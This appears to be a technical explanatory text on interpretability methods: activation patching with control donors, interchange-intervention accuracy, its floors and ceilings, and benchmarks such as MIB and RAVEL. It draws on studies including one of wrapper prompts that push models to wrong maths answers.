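Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, studied school mathematics problems with and without a wrapper, extra text that induces a wrong numeric answer. The model solves the plain problem in the donor run and answers the wrapped problem incorrectly in the recipient run. The patch replaces the recipient's activation at one layer with the donor's while the model generates the first token of its response, and the model then generates the rest without patching. The patch succeeds if the final number is correct. Tai kept only problems that the model solved without the wrapper and failed with it, so the success rate without a patch is zero by construction.

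A high success rate does not by itself show that the donor's activation carried something from the correct solution. The recipient prompt still contains the whole problem, so a patch that only weakened the wrapper's influence would also raise the success rate by letting the model solve the problem itself.

Tai proves that no number of results from the matched donor can separate these two explanations. Suppose two models give the same matched-donor results at every layer, with the correct answer restored in 45 per cent of cases at the chosen layer. In the first model, random noise restores the answer in 5 per cent of cases, so the content of the activation matters a great deal. In the second, noise also restores it in 45 per cent, so the content doesn't matter. An experimenter who has used only the matched donor has the same data for both models and must reach the same verdict, which is wrong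 for one of them. Choosing the verdict by tossing a coin doesn't help, since it will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of the models.

The proof generalises this example. For any set of matched-donor results with some success at the chosen layer, Tai constructs two models that fit the results but differ in how well noise works. The same argument covers the other controls. The success rates for the matched donor, noise and zeros don't determine the rate for an activation from another layer, so each question needs its own control.

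### Select, freeze and audit

Tai turns this into a procedure with three steps.

1. **Select.** Patch with the matched donor at every second layer and the last one, replacing the activation for the first 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 generated tokens. Test whether the layers differ by more than chance, and check the promising layers on problems that played no part in choosing them.
2. **Freeze.** Fix one layer and one patch length.
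3. **Audit.** On new problems, compare the matched donor with noise, zeros and the donor's activation from another layer.

The selection step used 30 problems for most combinations of model and wrapper, and its results show why the steps need separate data. When Tai split the problems into random halves, the same layer was best in both halves at most 49 per cent of the time in the three combinations that passed the selection test. Bands of layers were more stable. On the held-out halves, success rates were 18 to 45 percentage points higher inside the selected band than outside it. Success rates also fell after selection. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and the first kind of wrapper, the chosen layer restored 60 per cent of answers on the 30 selection problems, 47 per cent in a rerun on 100 problems, and 40 per cent in the audit.

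For the audit, Tai set a margin of 25 percentage points in advance. If the confidence interval for the matched donor's advantage over noise stays below that margin, the site receives the label "identity-light", meaning that the same problem's activation has no large advantage. The whole procedure allows up to a 20 per cent chance of a wrong label, with 5 points from selection and 15 from the audit. The margin and the error limit are both lenient. A donor that reliably beat noise by 15 points could still count as identity-light, so the label doesn't mean that content has no effect.

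### What noise and borrowed donors recovered

The table gives the percentage of problems on which each donor restored the correct answer. Each audit patched one token. The last row shows the Qwen test repeated on harder problems at the same layer.

| Model and wrapper | Problems | Matched donor | Noise | Zeros | Another layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, wrapper 1 | 100 | 45 | 42 (3 seeds) | 31 | 50 |
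| Qwen2.5-7B, wrapper 1 | 100 | 40 | 42 (1 seed) | 20 | 25 |
| Llama3-8B, wrapper 2 | 100 | 70 | 52 (1 seed) | 52 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrapper 2 | 22 | 45 | 36–50 (3 seeds) | 41 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrapper 1, harder problems | 50 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 22 |

With wrapper 1, noise did about as well as the correct solution's own activation. The matched donor's advantage over noise was 2.7 points in Llama (confidence interval −6.7 to 12.0) and −2 points in Qwen (−15 to 11). Its advantages over zeros were 14 and 20 points, both with intervals above zero, so an experimenter who had made only that comparison would probably have credited the activation's content. Tai attributes the difference between the two comparisons to the vector's size, because noise has the same scale as a real activation and zeros don't.

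Wrapper 2 gave the only clear sign that content matters, an 18-point advantage over noise in Llama (8 to 28). Even there, noise and zeros each restored about three quarters as many answers as the matched donor did. The result also rests on one random seed, and Tai treats it as a candidate until more seeds confirm it. The advantage is only 7 points from the margin. Tai's formula for a sufficient sample, $n = 2\ln(2/\alpha)/\Delta^2$, gives about 1,057 problems for reliably telling which side of the margin it is on, at $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\Delta = 0.07$. The formula is conservative, but 100 problems are far fewer. For Qwen with wrapper 2, 22 problems are too few to judge whether content matters.

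A control vector taken from another layer can do harm of its own. In Llama with wrapper 2, it restored 12 per cent of answers, while zeros restored 52 per cent. The matched donor's 58-point lead over this control therefore reflects the damage done by a vector from the wrong layer more than the value of the right one. With wrapper 1, the same control slightly outperformed the matched donor, perhaps because neighbouring layers hold similar content.

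For Qwen with wrapper 1, Tai also used donor activations from other problems. On the 30 selection problems, activations from the same problem restored 60 per cent of answers and activations from a different problem restored 43 per cent. In a related test on 31 problems, Tai used the same donor activation for every problem.

| Donor | Answers restored, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Same problem | 19 |
| One fixed donor | 17 |
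| Noise | 12 |
| Zeros | 5 |

One vector can't contain the solutions to 31 different problems. It must have either supplied something general, possibly the state of a model that is starting an ordinary solution, or disrupted the wrapper's influence. The samples are too small to show that the fixed donor is as good as the matched one, since each interval spans more than 30 points. But they show that a patch containing no information about the problem can restore many answers.

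A comparison without patching also suggests that the wrapper's influence is easy to disturb. When Tai had the model paraphrase the wrapped prompt first, it answered half of the 30 problems correctly. The audit covers only two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly run at reduced numerical precision, so the proportions may not carry over to other models, but the proof doesn't depend on those proportions.

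### Noise is a weak test in some designs

Noise worked far less well in Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026). The task was to complete a pattern of three arbitrary words in which the third repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). After ten examples, Google's Gemma 2-2B does this almost perfectly. With no examples, just the first two words, it followed the ABA rule 1 per cent of the time. Wessel averaged the outputs of selected attention heads over many ten-example prompts, scaled up the result and added it to the residual stream of the prompt without examples. This raised accuracy to 86 per cent, whereas adding a random vector of the same length gave 0.5 per cent.

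The results probably differ from Tai's because the recipient prompts contain different information. Tai's prompt contains everything needed to compute the correct answer, so a disturbance alone can lead the model to it. Wessel's prompt has no examples to indicate which rule applies, so a disturbance can't help the model recover the rule. Noise is a demanding control only when the recipient could reach the predicted answer without information from the donor.

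A donor with another value is a better test in Wessel's design. Patching selected heads from a ten-example ABA prompt made the model repeat the first word in 56 per cent of cases. Patching the same heads from an ABB prompt made it repeat the second word in 73 per cent, up from 8 per cent. The recipient was the same both times, so the donor must have determined which word the model repeated.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* used a design closer to Tai's, copying activations from a run in which Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step into a run that asked for the answer to the same question directly. The noise check described earlier ruled out disturbance as the explanation for most of the successes, but a patch could also raise accuracy by carrying only a tendency to reason, since the model answered 84.6 per cent of questions correctly with written reasoning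 and 8.7 per cent without it. The outputs are compatible with this explanation. Patches succeeded in 62.5 per cent of cases when the model then wrote out a full solution, compared with 10.8 per cent when it gave only a final answer. Noise can't test for this effect because it can't supply a tendency to reason, but an activation from the model's reasoning on a different problem could.

The study's headline figure is that at least one patch restored the correct answer in 99.5 per cent of problems. This should be compared with how often at least one of an equal number of noise patches restores it, because the study tried a patch for every generated token at every second layer. If noise had a 2 per cent chance of success on each of 200 independent attempts, at least one would succeed with probability $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98 per cent.

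### Donors that share the value and nothing else

A same-value donor can test a claim in two ways. If it has the recipient's value, patching should leave the output unchanged. If it has the matched donor's value but differs in everything else, patching should still produce the effect.

Wessel ran the second test with shuffled tokens. The ten-example donor and the one-example recipient shared an example in the ordinary experiment, but in the control the donor followed the same rule with entirely different words. The patched heads were those Wessel hypothesized to carry the abstract rule, and each condition used 200 prompts per rule.

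| Model | Recipient with one example | Recipient with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 83% accuracy with either donor (ABA) | 36% shuffled, 39% matched (ABA) |
| Gemma 2-2B | 69% of the matched effect kept (ABA) | 73% kept (ABA) |
| Qwen 3-4B | 52% kept (ABA) | 49% kept (ABB) |

In Llama, nearly the whole effect came from the rule. In Qwen, only about half of the effect remained when the words changed, so the same heads apparently also carried information about the particular tokens. With only the matched donor, the results from all three models would have seemed to support the claim that these heads carry an abstract rule.

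Lai and colleagues ran the first test in a more complicated task. Each prompt gave a small model one or more records of three integers and an arithmetic rule, and asked for a decision based on the rule's value. The donor and recipient had different rules and different numbers, so the hybrid answer was the one given by applying the donor's rule to the recipient's numbers. A same-rule donor differed only in its numbers and should have left the answer unchanged. A same-answer donor differed in both rule and numbers but had the same answer as the recipient, so copying a finished answer would not have changed the output. Random directions of equal length controlled for the effect of disturbing the activation.

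On 160 pairs in each evaluation, the patch gave no stable rule-specific advantage over these controls. This is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the rule at the chosen site, because control donors can only help interpret an effect, and the patch had almost none. It changed the activation by only 2 to 5 per cent of its length and the prediction in at most 1.6 per cent of cases. The untrained version of the model also answered only about 36 per cent of comparable questions correctly.

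### Wrong-source donors and how to read them

A wrong-source control takes the activation from another case in the dataset and leaves the rest of the intervention unchanged. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, used one to test how models handle temporary definitions. A prompt might say that in a certain game "small" means "big", then ask for a synonym of "small". The word's usual meaning pulls the model towards "tiny". The donor prompt gives the same definition to a neutral word, which has no such pull.

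Wang patched three positions at once: the defined word, the word "big" in the definition, and the defined word in the question. This restored almost all of the advantage of "big" over "tiny" that the familiar word had removed, and mean recovery was between 0.92 and 1.06 in five small models. In the control, Wang kept two of the matched activations and replaced only the one at "big" with the corresponding activation from another definition. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and its mean was negative in every model.

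The size of this fall exaggerates what the matched activation contributed. Patching only the other two positions already gave recoveries of 0.59 to 0.89, so adding the right activation at "big" gained between 0.11 and 0.36. The gap between the right and the wrong activation was much larger, between 1.54 and 5.26, mostly because the wrong donor did harm. If the other definition was "hot means cold", its activation probably passed "cold" to later layers as the defined meaning, which would lower the score of "big". The score of the correct word fell by 7.7 to 16.9 logits with the wrong donor, and by at most 7.0 with the right one. Wang notes that a cleaner control would use another definition with the same target word, to separate the word's identity from its link to the defined word.

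The control also showed that a falling score for the familiar word is poor evidence of success, because that score fell even further under the wrong-source patches than under the matched patch.

Deng and colleagues varied the position of the patch as well as its source. Copying the donor's activations to the blanked-out part of the passage raised accuracy to 56.7 per cent at both layer 12 and layer 16, measured on 120 questions with one seed. Writing the same activations at the wrong positions gave 10.0 per cent at layer 12 and 40.8 per cent at layer 16. At layer 16, the model could apparently use the fact even when it was in the wrong place, so successful patching at that layer doesn't show that the chosen positions normally hold the fact.

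Wrong-source controls matter even more when the intervention has trained parameters, because training can store answers in them. Deng and colleagues trained several methods for passing information between runs. The method that first looked strongest on activations failed the wrong-source control, while a lower-scoring one passed. In a related test, a trained method could read from several donor runs, only one of which contained the answer. With more runs, it began to give some correct answers even when no run contained them. Deng and colleagues therefore also recommend evaluating on questions whose answers never occurred in training.

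### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

Control donors test whether the patch's effect depends on the right content, but not whether the patch transferred only that content. An activation at a city's name can hold the city's country, language, continent and more, and overwriting the whole vector replaces all of it. If the experimenter asks only about the country, the result looks the same as if the patch had moved the country alone.

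Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a test for this, *RAVEL*, from prompts about several attributes of the same entities. For a tested attribute $A$, it uses two scores:

$$\text{Cause} = \Pr(\text{answer about } A \text{ matches the donor})$$

$$\text{Iso} = \Pr(\text{answer about another attribute matches the recipient})$$

"Iso" stands for isolation. The overall score is the average of the two scores across the attributes. Suppose the recipient's city is Lyon, the donor's is Osaka and the tested attribute is the country. The experimenter applies the same patch while asking three different questions, and the table shows idealised results.

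| Intervention | Country | Language | Continent | Cause | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | France | French | Europe | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whole activation | Japan | Japanese | Asia | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the part encoding the country | Japan | French | Europe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overwrite that destroys all three answers | other | other | other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter should report both scores, because their average doesn't distinguish a patch with no effect, which has a perfect Iso, from a patch that replaces the entire city, which has a perfect Cause. The two cities should also have different languages. If the donor were Montreal, French would be the expected answer for both cities, so an unchanged answer would not show that the patch had left the language alone.

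Iso can also be low when the patch transfers only one attribute. If the model infers the continent from the country, changing only the country to Japan should also change its answer about the continent to "Asia". Attributes that don't follow from one another give a clearer test.

In Merin's experiment with capitals, described earlier, patching only the part that encoded the country worked almost as often as patching the whole activation. Both success rates measure only Cause, that is, whether the intended change occurred. To measure isolation, an experimenter would have to apply the same two patches while asking about something else, such as the city's population or the river it stands on.

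Finding the part of an activation that holds one attribute usually takes training. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods for finding it in *MIB*, a benchmark whose tasks include *RAVEL*. Distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant subspace from examples of successful swaps, performed best. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained without labels to split activations into separate components, or features. These features did no better than the model's individual neurons.

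## Computing and reading interchange-intervention accuracy

For a few pairs of inputs, an experimenter can easily work out by hand which answer a hypothesis predicts after a patch. To calculate interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) over thousands of pairs, the experimenter writes the hypothesis as a small program that makes the predictions. IIA is a single percentage that is easy to misread.

### The causal model and its alignment

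Researchers call the small program a causal model. It consists of named variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for computing each variable from the others. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a task about four shapes $a_1, \dots, a_4$, each a pentagon, a square or a triangle. The answer is True if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One causal model for the task is

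$$E_1 = (a_1 = a_2), \qquad E_2 = (a_3 = a_4), \qquad O = (E_1 = E_2),$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the intermediate variables and $O$ is the output.

An alignment assigns each variable in the causal model a group of neurons in the network, and no two groups may overlap. Neurons outside these groups are not part of the explanation. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for the shapes task, with eight neurons in its first hidden layer. They aligned the first four with $E_1$ and the other four with $E_2$.

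The alignment also needs a map from activations to values. The experimenter gets this map by running the network and the causal model on the same input. If $E_2$ is True for that input, the activation of the four neurons aligned with $E_2$ stands for True. If two inputs produce the same activation but different values of $E_2$, no such map exists and the hypothesis is wrong. An activation that no input produces has no assigned value, so the test uses only activations from real runs.

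An interchange intervention makes the same substitution in the causal model and the network. Suppose the recipient is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the donor is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). $E_2$ is False for the recipient and True for the donor. In the causal model, the experimenter keeps the recipient's shapes and sets $E_2$ to True. Because $E_1$ is also True, the output becomes True. In the network, the experimenter copies the donor's activation into the four neurons aligned with $E_2$, and the network also outputs True. The correct answer for each original input is False, so True is a hybrid answer.

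### The formula and the procedure

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, gave the score a formula. With $r$ for the recipient, $d$ for the donor and $S$ for the set of ordered pairs, the score for a variable $V$ is

$$\mathrm{IIA}(V) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(r,d)\in S} \mathbb{1}\Big[\kappa\big(N_{\Pi_V \leftarrow \Pi_V(d)}(r)\big) = C_{V \leftarrow V(d)}(r)\Big].$$

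$C_{V \leftarrow V(d)}(r)$ is the causal model's output for the recipient when $V$ has the donor's value. $N_{\Pi_V \leftarrow \Pi_V(d)}(r)$ is the network's output for the recipient when the site $\Pi_V$ has the donor's activation. The function $\kappa$ translates the network's output into the causal model's terms, for instance by picking the answer with the highest score. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if this translated output matches the causal model's output and 0 otherwise. If the donor and the recipient are always the same input, the formula reduces to ordinary accuracy.

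The procedure has eight steps.

1. Write the causal model and check that it gives the correct answer to every input in the task.
2. Choose a variable and the site that supposedly carries it.
3. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
4. Draw ordered pairs of inputs, each with a recipient and a donor.
5. Run the causal model on the donor and note the variable's value. Then run it on the recipient with the variable set to that value. The output is the prediction.
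6. Patch the donor's activation at the site into the network's recipient run.
7. Compare the patched output with the prediction, and also with the recipient answer and the donor answer.
8. Divide the number of matches by the number of pairs.

A site found by searching needs a final score on new pairs, as in Tai's audit. In *PLOT*, a method for locating variables, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) used one set of pairs to find candidate sites, another to choose the intervention's settings, and a third for the reported score.

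### What a perfect score claims

Geiger and colleagues call the causal model an abstraction of the network when the two agree on every ordered pair of inputs. By this they mean that the network reaches its answers through a state that plays the same role as the variable. This is a stronger claim than that both systems give the same answers, because they also agree after interventions inside the network.

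For a causal model with several variables, the test must also cover joint substitutions. The shapes task has 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 ordered pairs for each variable. Setting $E_1$ from one donor and $E_2$ from another requires 531,441 combinations of a recipient and two donors. Geiger and colleagues ran all the single and double substitutions on their hand-built network, and it agreed with the causal model every time.

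Nobody can test every pair of inputs to a language model, so published scores come from samples. If 1,000 random pairs produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, but any failures that do exist might all involve one rare kind of input. Chang and colleagues therefore treat a high IIA as support for the proposed match on the pairs tested, not as proof of an exact abstraction.

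The meaning of a lower score is less clear. Under the strict definition, two models either stand in the relation or don't, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticises. Geiger and colleagues therefore also define approximate abstraction, for which the experimenter chooses a measure of similarity between the two systems, a distribution of interventions and a way to summarise the results. IIA is the version that counts exact matches and takes the average. Their 2022 paper suggests that the higher the score, the more a researcher may reason about the causal model in place of the network. That advice is safe only if the failures are spread evenly. A score of 90 per cent could mean that one pair in ten fails at random, or that the hypothesis is always wrong for a particular tenth of the pairs.

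### A network with every answer right and an IIA of 81.25 per cent

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which a network solves its task perfectly but doesn't match the obvious causal model. The task is to compute "P and Q", with 1 for True and 0 for False. The network has two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = 0.45P + 0.05Q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05P + 0.5Q,$$

and answers True if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are True and at most 0.55 otherwise, so all four answers are correct.

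The causal model has one variable for the value of P and one for the value of Q, aligned with $h_1$ and $h_2$. Each variable has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 interventions. The network agreed with the causal model on 26 of them, an IIA of 81.25 per cent. The paper gives only the totals, but one can work out which pairs fail from the weights. Three of the six failures occur when the experimenter exchanges P.

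| Recipient (P, Q) | Donor (P, Q) | Predicted answer | $h_1$ from donor + $h_2$ from recipient | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True | True, False | True | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 | False |
| False, True | True, True | True | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | False |
| True, True | True, False | True | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 | False |

In the last row, P is True for both inputs, so the exchange should change nothing. But it changes the answer because $h_1$ also contains a little of Q, and the network needs that contribution to get above 1. The network's ordinary answers can't show this problem, because a patch can create a hidden state that none of the four inputs produces, such as (0.45, 0.50) in the first row.

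A small change to the weights removed the mismatch. Geiger and colleagues trained the network for a single step on one failing intervention, with the causal model's prediction as the target. The IIA rose to 100 per cent, and the four ordinary answers stayed correct.

### A floor, a ceiling and a breakdown by pair type

An IIA of 81.25 per cent is less impressive when compared with what a worthless site would score. The following baselines for the same task are an original calculation, not a result from the paper. They cover all 16 ordered pairs for an exchange of P, where the predicted answer is "donor's P and recipient's Q".

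Patching an unused site leaves the recipient's answer unchanged. That answer matches the prediction unless the recipient's Q is True and the two inputs differ in P, which happens in four of the 16 pairs, so the site scores 75 per cent. A site that copies the donor's finished answer gets the same score, because it is wrong only in the four pairs where the donor's P is True and the inputs differ in Q. A broken network that always answers False also scores 75 per cent, because the prediction is True in only four pairs.

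The pairs fall into four types, depending on whether the prediction agrees with the recipient answer, the donor answer, both or neither. The table shows how many pairs of each type match the prediction.

| Prediction agrees with | Pairs | Unused site | Copied answer | Always False | The network above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Recipient answer only | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
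| Donor answer only | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 |

In nine of the 16 pairs, ignoring the patch, copying the donor's answer and using the donor's P all give the same output. Only one pair separates the hypothesis from both alternatives. In that pair, the recipient has P False and Q True, and the donor has P True and Q False. The correct answer for each input is False, but the hypothesis predicts True after the patch. The example network gets this pair wrong. After P is exchanged, it answers True only when the recipient and donor inputs are both (True, True), so it matches the hypothesis on just one more pair than the broken network does.

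An IIA therefore needs a stated floor, which is the best score a site could get without carrying the variable. The floor depends on the task. If all 81 inputs to the shapes task are equally likely, a site that does nothing and a site that copies the answer both score 5/9 (56 per cent) on an exchange of $E_2$. The floor can be close to zero when there are many possible answers and the experimenter picks pairs for which the recipient, donor and hybrid answers all differ. If there are only two possible answers, the three can't all differ, so the experimenter should look for pairs in which the hybrid answer differs from both the recipient and donor answers.

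The score also needs a ceiling, since He and Wu's less trained models apparently missed most of their hybrid answers because they were bad at the task. A sensible ceiling is the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs with the hybrid combination of values. Removing donors and recipients that the network gets wrong doesn't guarantee a ceiling of 100 per cent, because the network may still get the hybrid input wrong.

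With both limits, an experimenter can report how much of the available range a site covers:

$$\frac{\mathrm{IIA} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}} = \frac{81.25 - 75}{100 - 75} = 0.25.$$

Even this figure hides the failure on the one decisive pair, so the score for each type of pair should appear beside it.

### How the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses the score

Mueller and colleagues made IIA the main score in one of *MIB*'s two tracks. Participants submit a site in a language model and a method for picking out the part of the activation that carries a given variable. The benchmark exchanges that part between fixed pairs of inputs and compares the outputs with those of a causal model. It excludes pairs in which the language model answers either input incorrectly. For the indirect object task, the benchmark instead of IIA uses the squared difference between the language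 model's logits and the causal model's.

In the addition task, the variable is the 1 carried from the ones column to the tens column. The recipient might be 17 + 25, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and the donor 30 + 47, where 0 + 7 does not. Removing the carry from the recipient should change its answer from 42 to 32. Half of the donors are random, and the others are constructed so that the exchange always changes the answer, such as 11 + 71 for the recipient 17 + 75.

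This description implies a floor of about 25 per cent. An unused site would match the prediction for about half of the random pairs, since the carry is often the same in both inputs, and for none of the constructed pairs. A site that held only the finished sum would almost never match for the random pairs. But in the constructed example the donor's answer is 82, which is also what 17 + 75 gives without the carry. If all the constructed pairs follow this pattern, such a site would score about 50 per cent overall.

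| Method of choosing what to exchange | Gemma-2 2B: average over layers (best layer) | Llama-3.1 8B: average over layers (best layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Selected neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Distributed alignment search | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |

Gemma's average scores are only a few points above the floor set by doing nothing, and even its best layer scores below what copying might achieve. Llama's best score, 65 per cent, is higher than either alternative would explain, but many pairs still don't match the prediction. Llama may have a carry variable that is mixed with other information or used only for some sums.

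The multiple-choice tasks show why the kind of donor matters. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. To make donors, Mueller and colleagues change the position of the correct option, the option letters, or both. In the illustration below, the recipient's options are A, B, C and D, and the fourth is correct.

| Donor's letters | Donor's correct option | Prediction if the site carries the position | Prediction if the site carries the letter |
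|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | second (B) | B | B |
| Q, K, M, T | fourth (T) | D | T |
| Q, K, M, T | second (K) | B | K |

Suppose the hypothesis is that the site carries the position. A site that copies the letter instead would still pass the first row, and an unused site would pass the second because the recipient's answer is already D. Only the third row rules out both. If the three kinds of donor count equally, either of these sites would score one third.

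The scores for position are mostly well above that. In Llama, distributed alignment search averaged 77 per cent and reached 91 at the best layer, compared with 46 and 68 for the whole activation. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exchanging the whole activation scored 99 per cent for both the position and the letter, each at its own best layer. These can't be the same site, because the two predictions conflict for two of the three kinds of donor. Like the models in the request-patching study, Qwen apparently holds a variable at one stage and the finished answer at another. The averages over layers, 49 and 35 per cent, would have hidden this because they include many layers where the variable isn't present.

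A later competition based on the benchmark produced higher scores, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) attributes substantial improvements to methods that use nonlinear functions to locate variables. These methods have more freedom to find a part of the activation that produces the right outputs, so their scores need stricter checks.

### What an average hides

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find out which inputs a causal model explains. They begin with a candidate site and the inputs that the network answers correctly. They then patch in both directions between pairs of inputs. Two inputs count as interchangeable only if the network gives the predicted answer both times, for every variable in the causal model.

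The results form a graph, with a point for each input and a line between every two interchangeable inputs. If every pair of points in a group is connected, the causal model never fails on those inputs. Requiring every pair to be connected would leave only small groups, because one failed patch excludes an input. Li and colleagues therefore look for a large group in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are connected. They call this group the target bucket and put the remaining inputs in another bucket.

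Choosing inputs by their patched outputs would normally be circular, so the last step tests the buckets on inputs that played no part in the search. Li and colleagues train a classifier to predict an input's bucket from either a description of the input or the network's activations, then apply it to these new inputs. If IIA is also high among those it places in the target bucket, the boundary reflects something real about the network.

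Li and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between two input tokens. The fine-tuned model answered 99.7 per cent of test questions correctly. They deliberately used an incomplete causal model whose only variable was the final answer. Distributed alignment search found a site at layer 7, well before the end of the input, with an IIA of 0.78 for that answer.

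The buckets explained this intermediate score. In the target bucket, "A and B" was False, so the final answer was the same as C. In the other bucket, "A and B" was True. The site evidently carried C, which an experimenter could mistake for the final answer when "A and B" was False.

A calculation supports this diagnosis. A, B and C are each True half the time. If the site carries only C, the patched output is correct whenever the donor's C is True. When the donor's C is False, the output is correct if "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which happens in 5/8 of random pairs. The expected IIA is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8, or about 0.81, close to the observed 0.78. An unused site would have an expected IIA of about 0.53.

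Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the causal model as a variable. They found one site that carried it almost perfectly and an earlier site that partially matched it. When they applied the same method to the earlier site, it split the inputs by the value of A. In two rounds, they had expanded the causal model from only an output to all the steps of the formula.

The second task was the list task of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, run on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct with ten groups. The hypothesis was that the model retrieves an item by its position in the list. Only 24 per cent of input pairs were interchangeable. The target bucket contained mostly questions about the first three groups and the last one, which matches the earlier finding that retrieval by position works at the ends of a list but fails in the middle.

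| Inputs | Interchangeable pairs | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24% | not uniform across positions |
| New inputs, bucket chosen by position in the list | 81% | 90% |
| New inputs, bucket chosen from the network's activations | 97% | 98% |

The share of interchangeable pairs is stricter than IIA because it requires success in both directions. If 90 per cent of patches succeed and the two directions are independent, both succeed in 81 per cent of pairs. The better result with activations suggests that they contain information about when the position mechanism works. A classifier can also raise the IIA by leaving out difficult inputs, so the size of the bucket matters as much as its IIA.

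Each bucket needs its own floor. In the bucket where "A and B" is True, the final answer is always True, so even an unused site would score 100 per cent. Accuracy in the bucket where "A and B" is False does provide evidence, because the answer there still varies with C.

The same problem affects the third task, which used cities from *RAVEL* and Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues tested a part of the activation that a variant of distributed alignment search had trained to carry a city's language without its other attributes. The IIA on new pairs was only 14.3 per cent, but it was about 98 per cent within two groups of cities, one English-speaking and the other Spanish-speaking. An unused site would also pass within each group, so the high scores are no evidence that the site carries the language, even for these cities. The informative result is that exchanges between languages mostly failed.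 Li and colleagues similarly conclude that the training kept other attributes out but lost most of the information about language.

The method also depends on the causal model and the site that the experimenter supplies. Li and colleagues mostly tested one-variable causal models, and they expect large buckets to be harder to find when several variables interact.

### Several causal models can fit the same network

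A high score for one causal model doesn't rule out a different one. For example, several algorithms can compute "P or Q, but not both" (XOR). One combines "P or Q" with "P and Q", and another combines "P and not Q" with "Q and not P". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested two candidate algorithms against every possible group of neurons. Both reached an IIA of 100 per cent. The search found 159 perfect alignments, not counting those covered by a broader alignment.

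Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of two to five neurons on various logical functions. The median number of perfect alignments grew with network size, from 8 in the smallest networks to 3,700 in the largest. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. Adding noise to the training inputs made no significant difference.

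Some of this multiplicity is harmless, because the same variable can be present at several sites, such as successive layers, and a perfect score at each would be correct. It is a greater problem when two algorithms with different intermediate steps both score well, because a researcher who tested only one would take its score as evidence of how the network computes its answer.

The "(A and B) or C" example has this weakness. The formula is equivalent to "(A or C) and (B or C)", and Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 uses the first form, because they found a site for "A and B". To exclude the second form, an experimenter would also have to search for "A or C" and "B or C" and show that no site carries either one.

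One response that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to accept more than one explanation, provided that each predicts what the network does and helps people control it. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change an output, but it doesn't support a claim about which steps the network takes. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and in testing it with several independent methods.

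It is uncertain how far the result extends to language models. With two binary inputs, there are only 16 ordered pairs for each variable, and many wrong causal models will pass such a short test. A task with many possible values gives a wrong model far more chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might disappear in larger models, but argue that someone would have to demonstrate this. In their one larger experiment, on a network that classified handwritten digits, they found thousands of subnetworks that reproduced the behaviour of its last layers, but they didn't measure IIA.

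### When a perfect score accepts a wrong description

A causal model with the wrong cause can also satisfy the definition of causal abstraction. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows this with a system that has two inputs, $u_1$ and $u_2$. The first input sets an intermediate value $m$, which sets the output. The second input has no effect on the output. In the example, the two inputs are always equal, so the only cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

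A causal model in which $u_2$ sets $m$ and $m$ sets the output gives the right values for $m$ and the output on both permitted inputs. It also matches the system under interventions on $m$. For example, if the input is (0, 0) and the experimenter sets $m$ to 1, both output 1. The causal model therefore satisfies the definition, although it makes the output depend on $u_2$, which has no effect in the system. The mistake appears only when the inputs differ, as with (1, 0), where the system outputs 1 and the causal model outputs 0.

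One commenter replied that every causal abstraction holds relative to a set of inputs, since for any system and any abstraction of it, one can construct another system that behaves identically on those inputs but differently on a new one. Another commenter suggested adding the condition $u_1 = u_2$ to the causal model, since explanations that hold only on typical inputs can still be useful. The post's author agreed that the condition would make the predictions correct, but did not accept that it would make the explanation a good one, since $u_1$ produces the output and $u_2$ doesn't, even when the two are equal.

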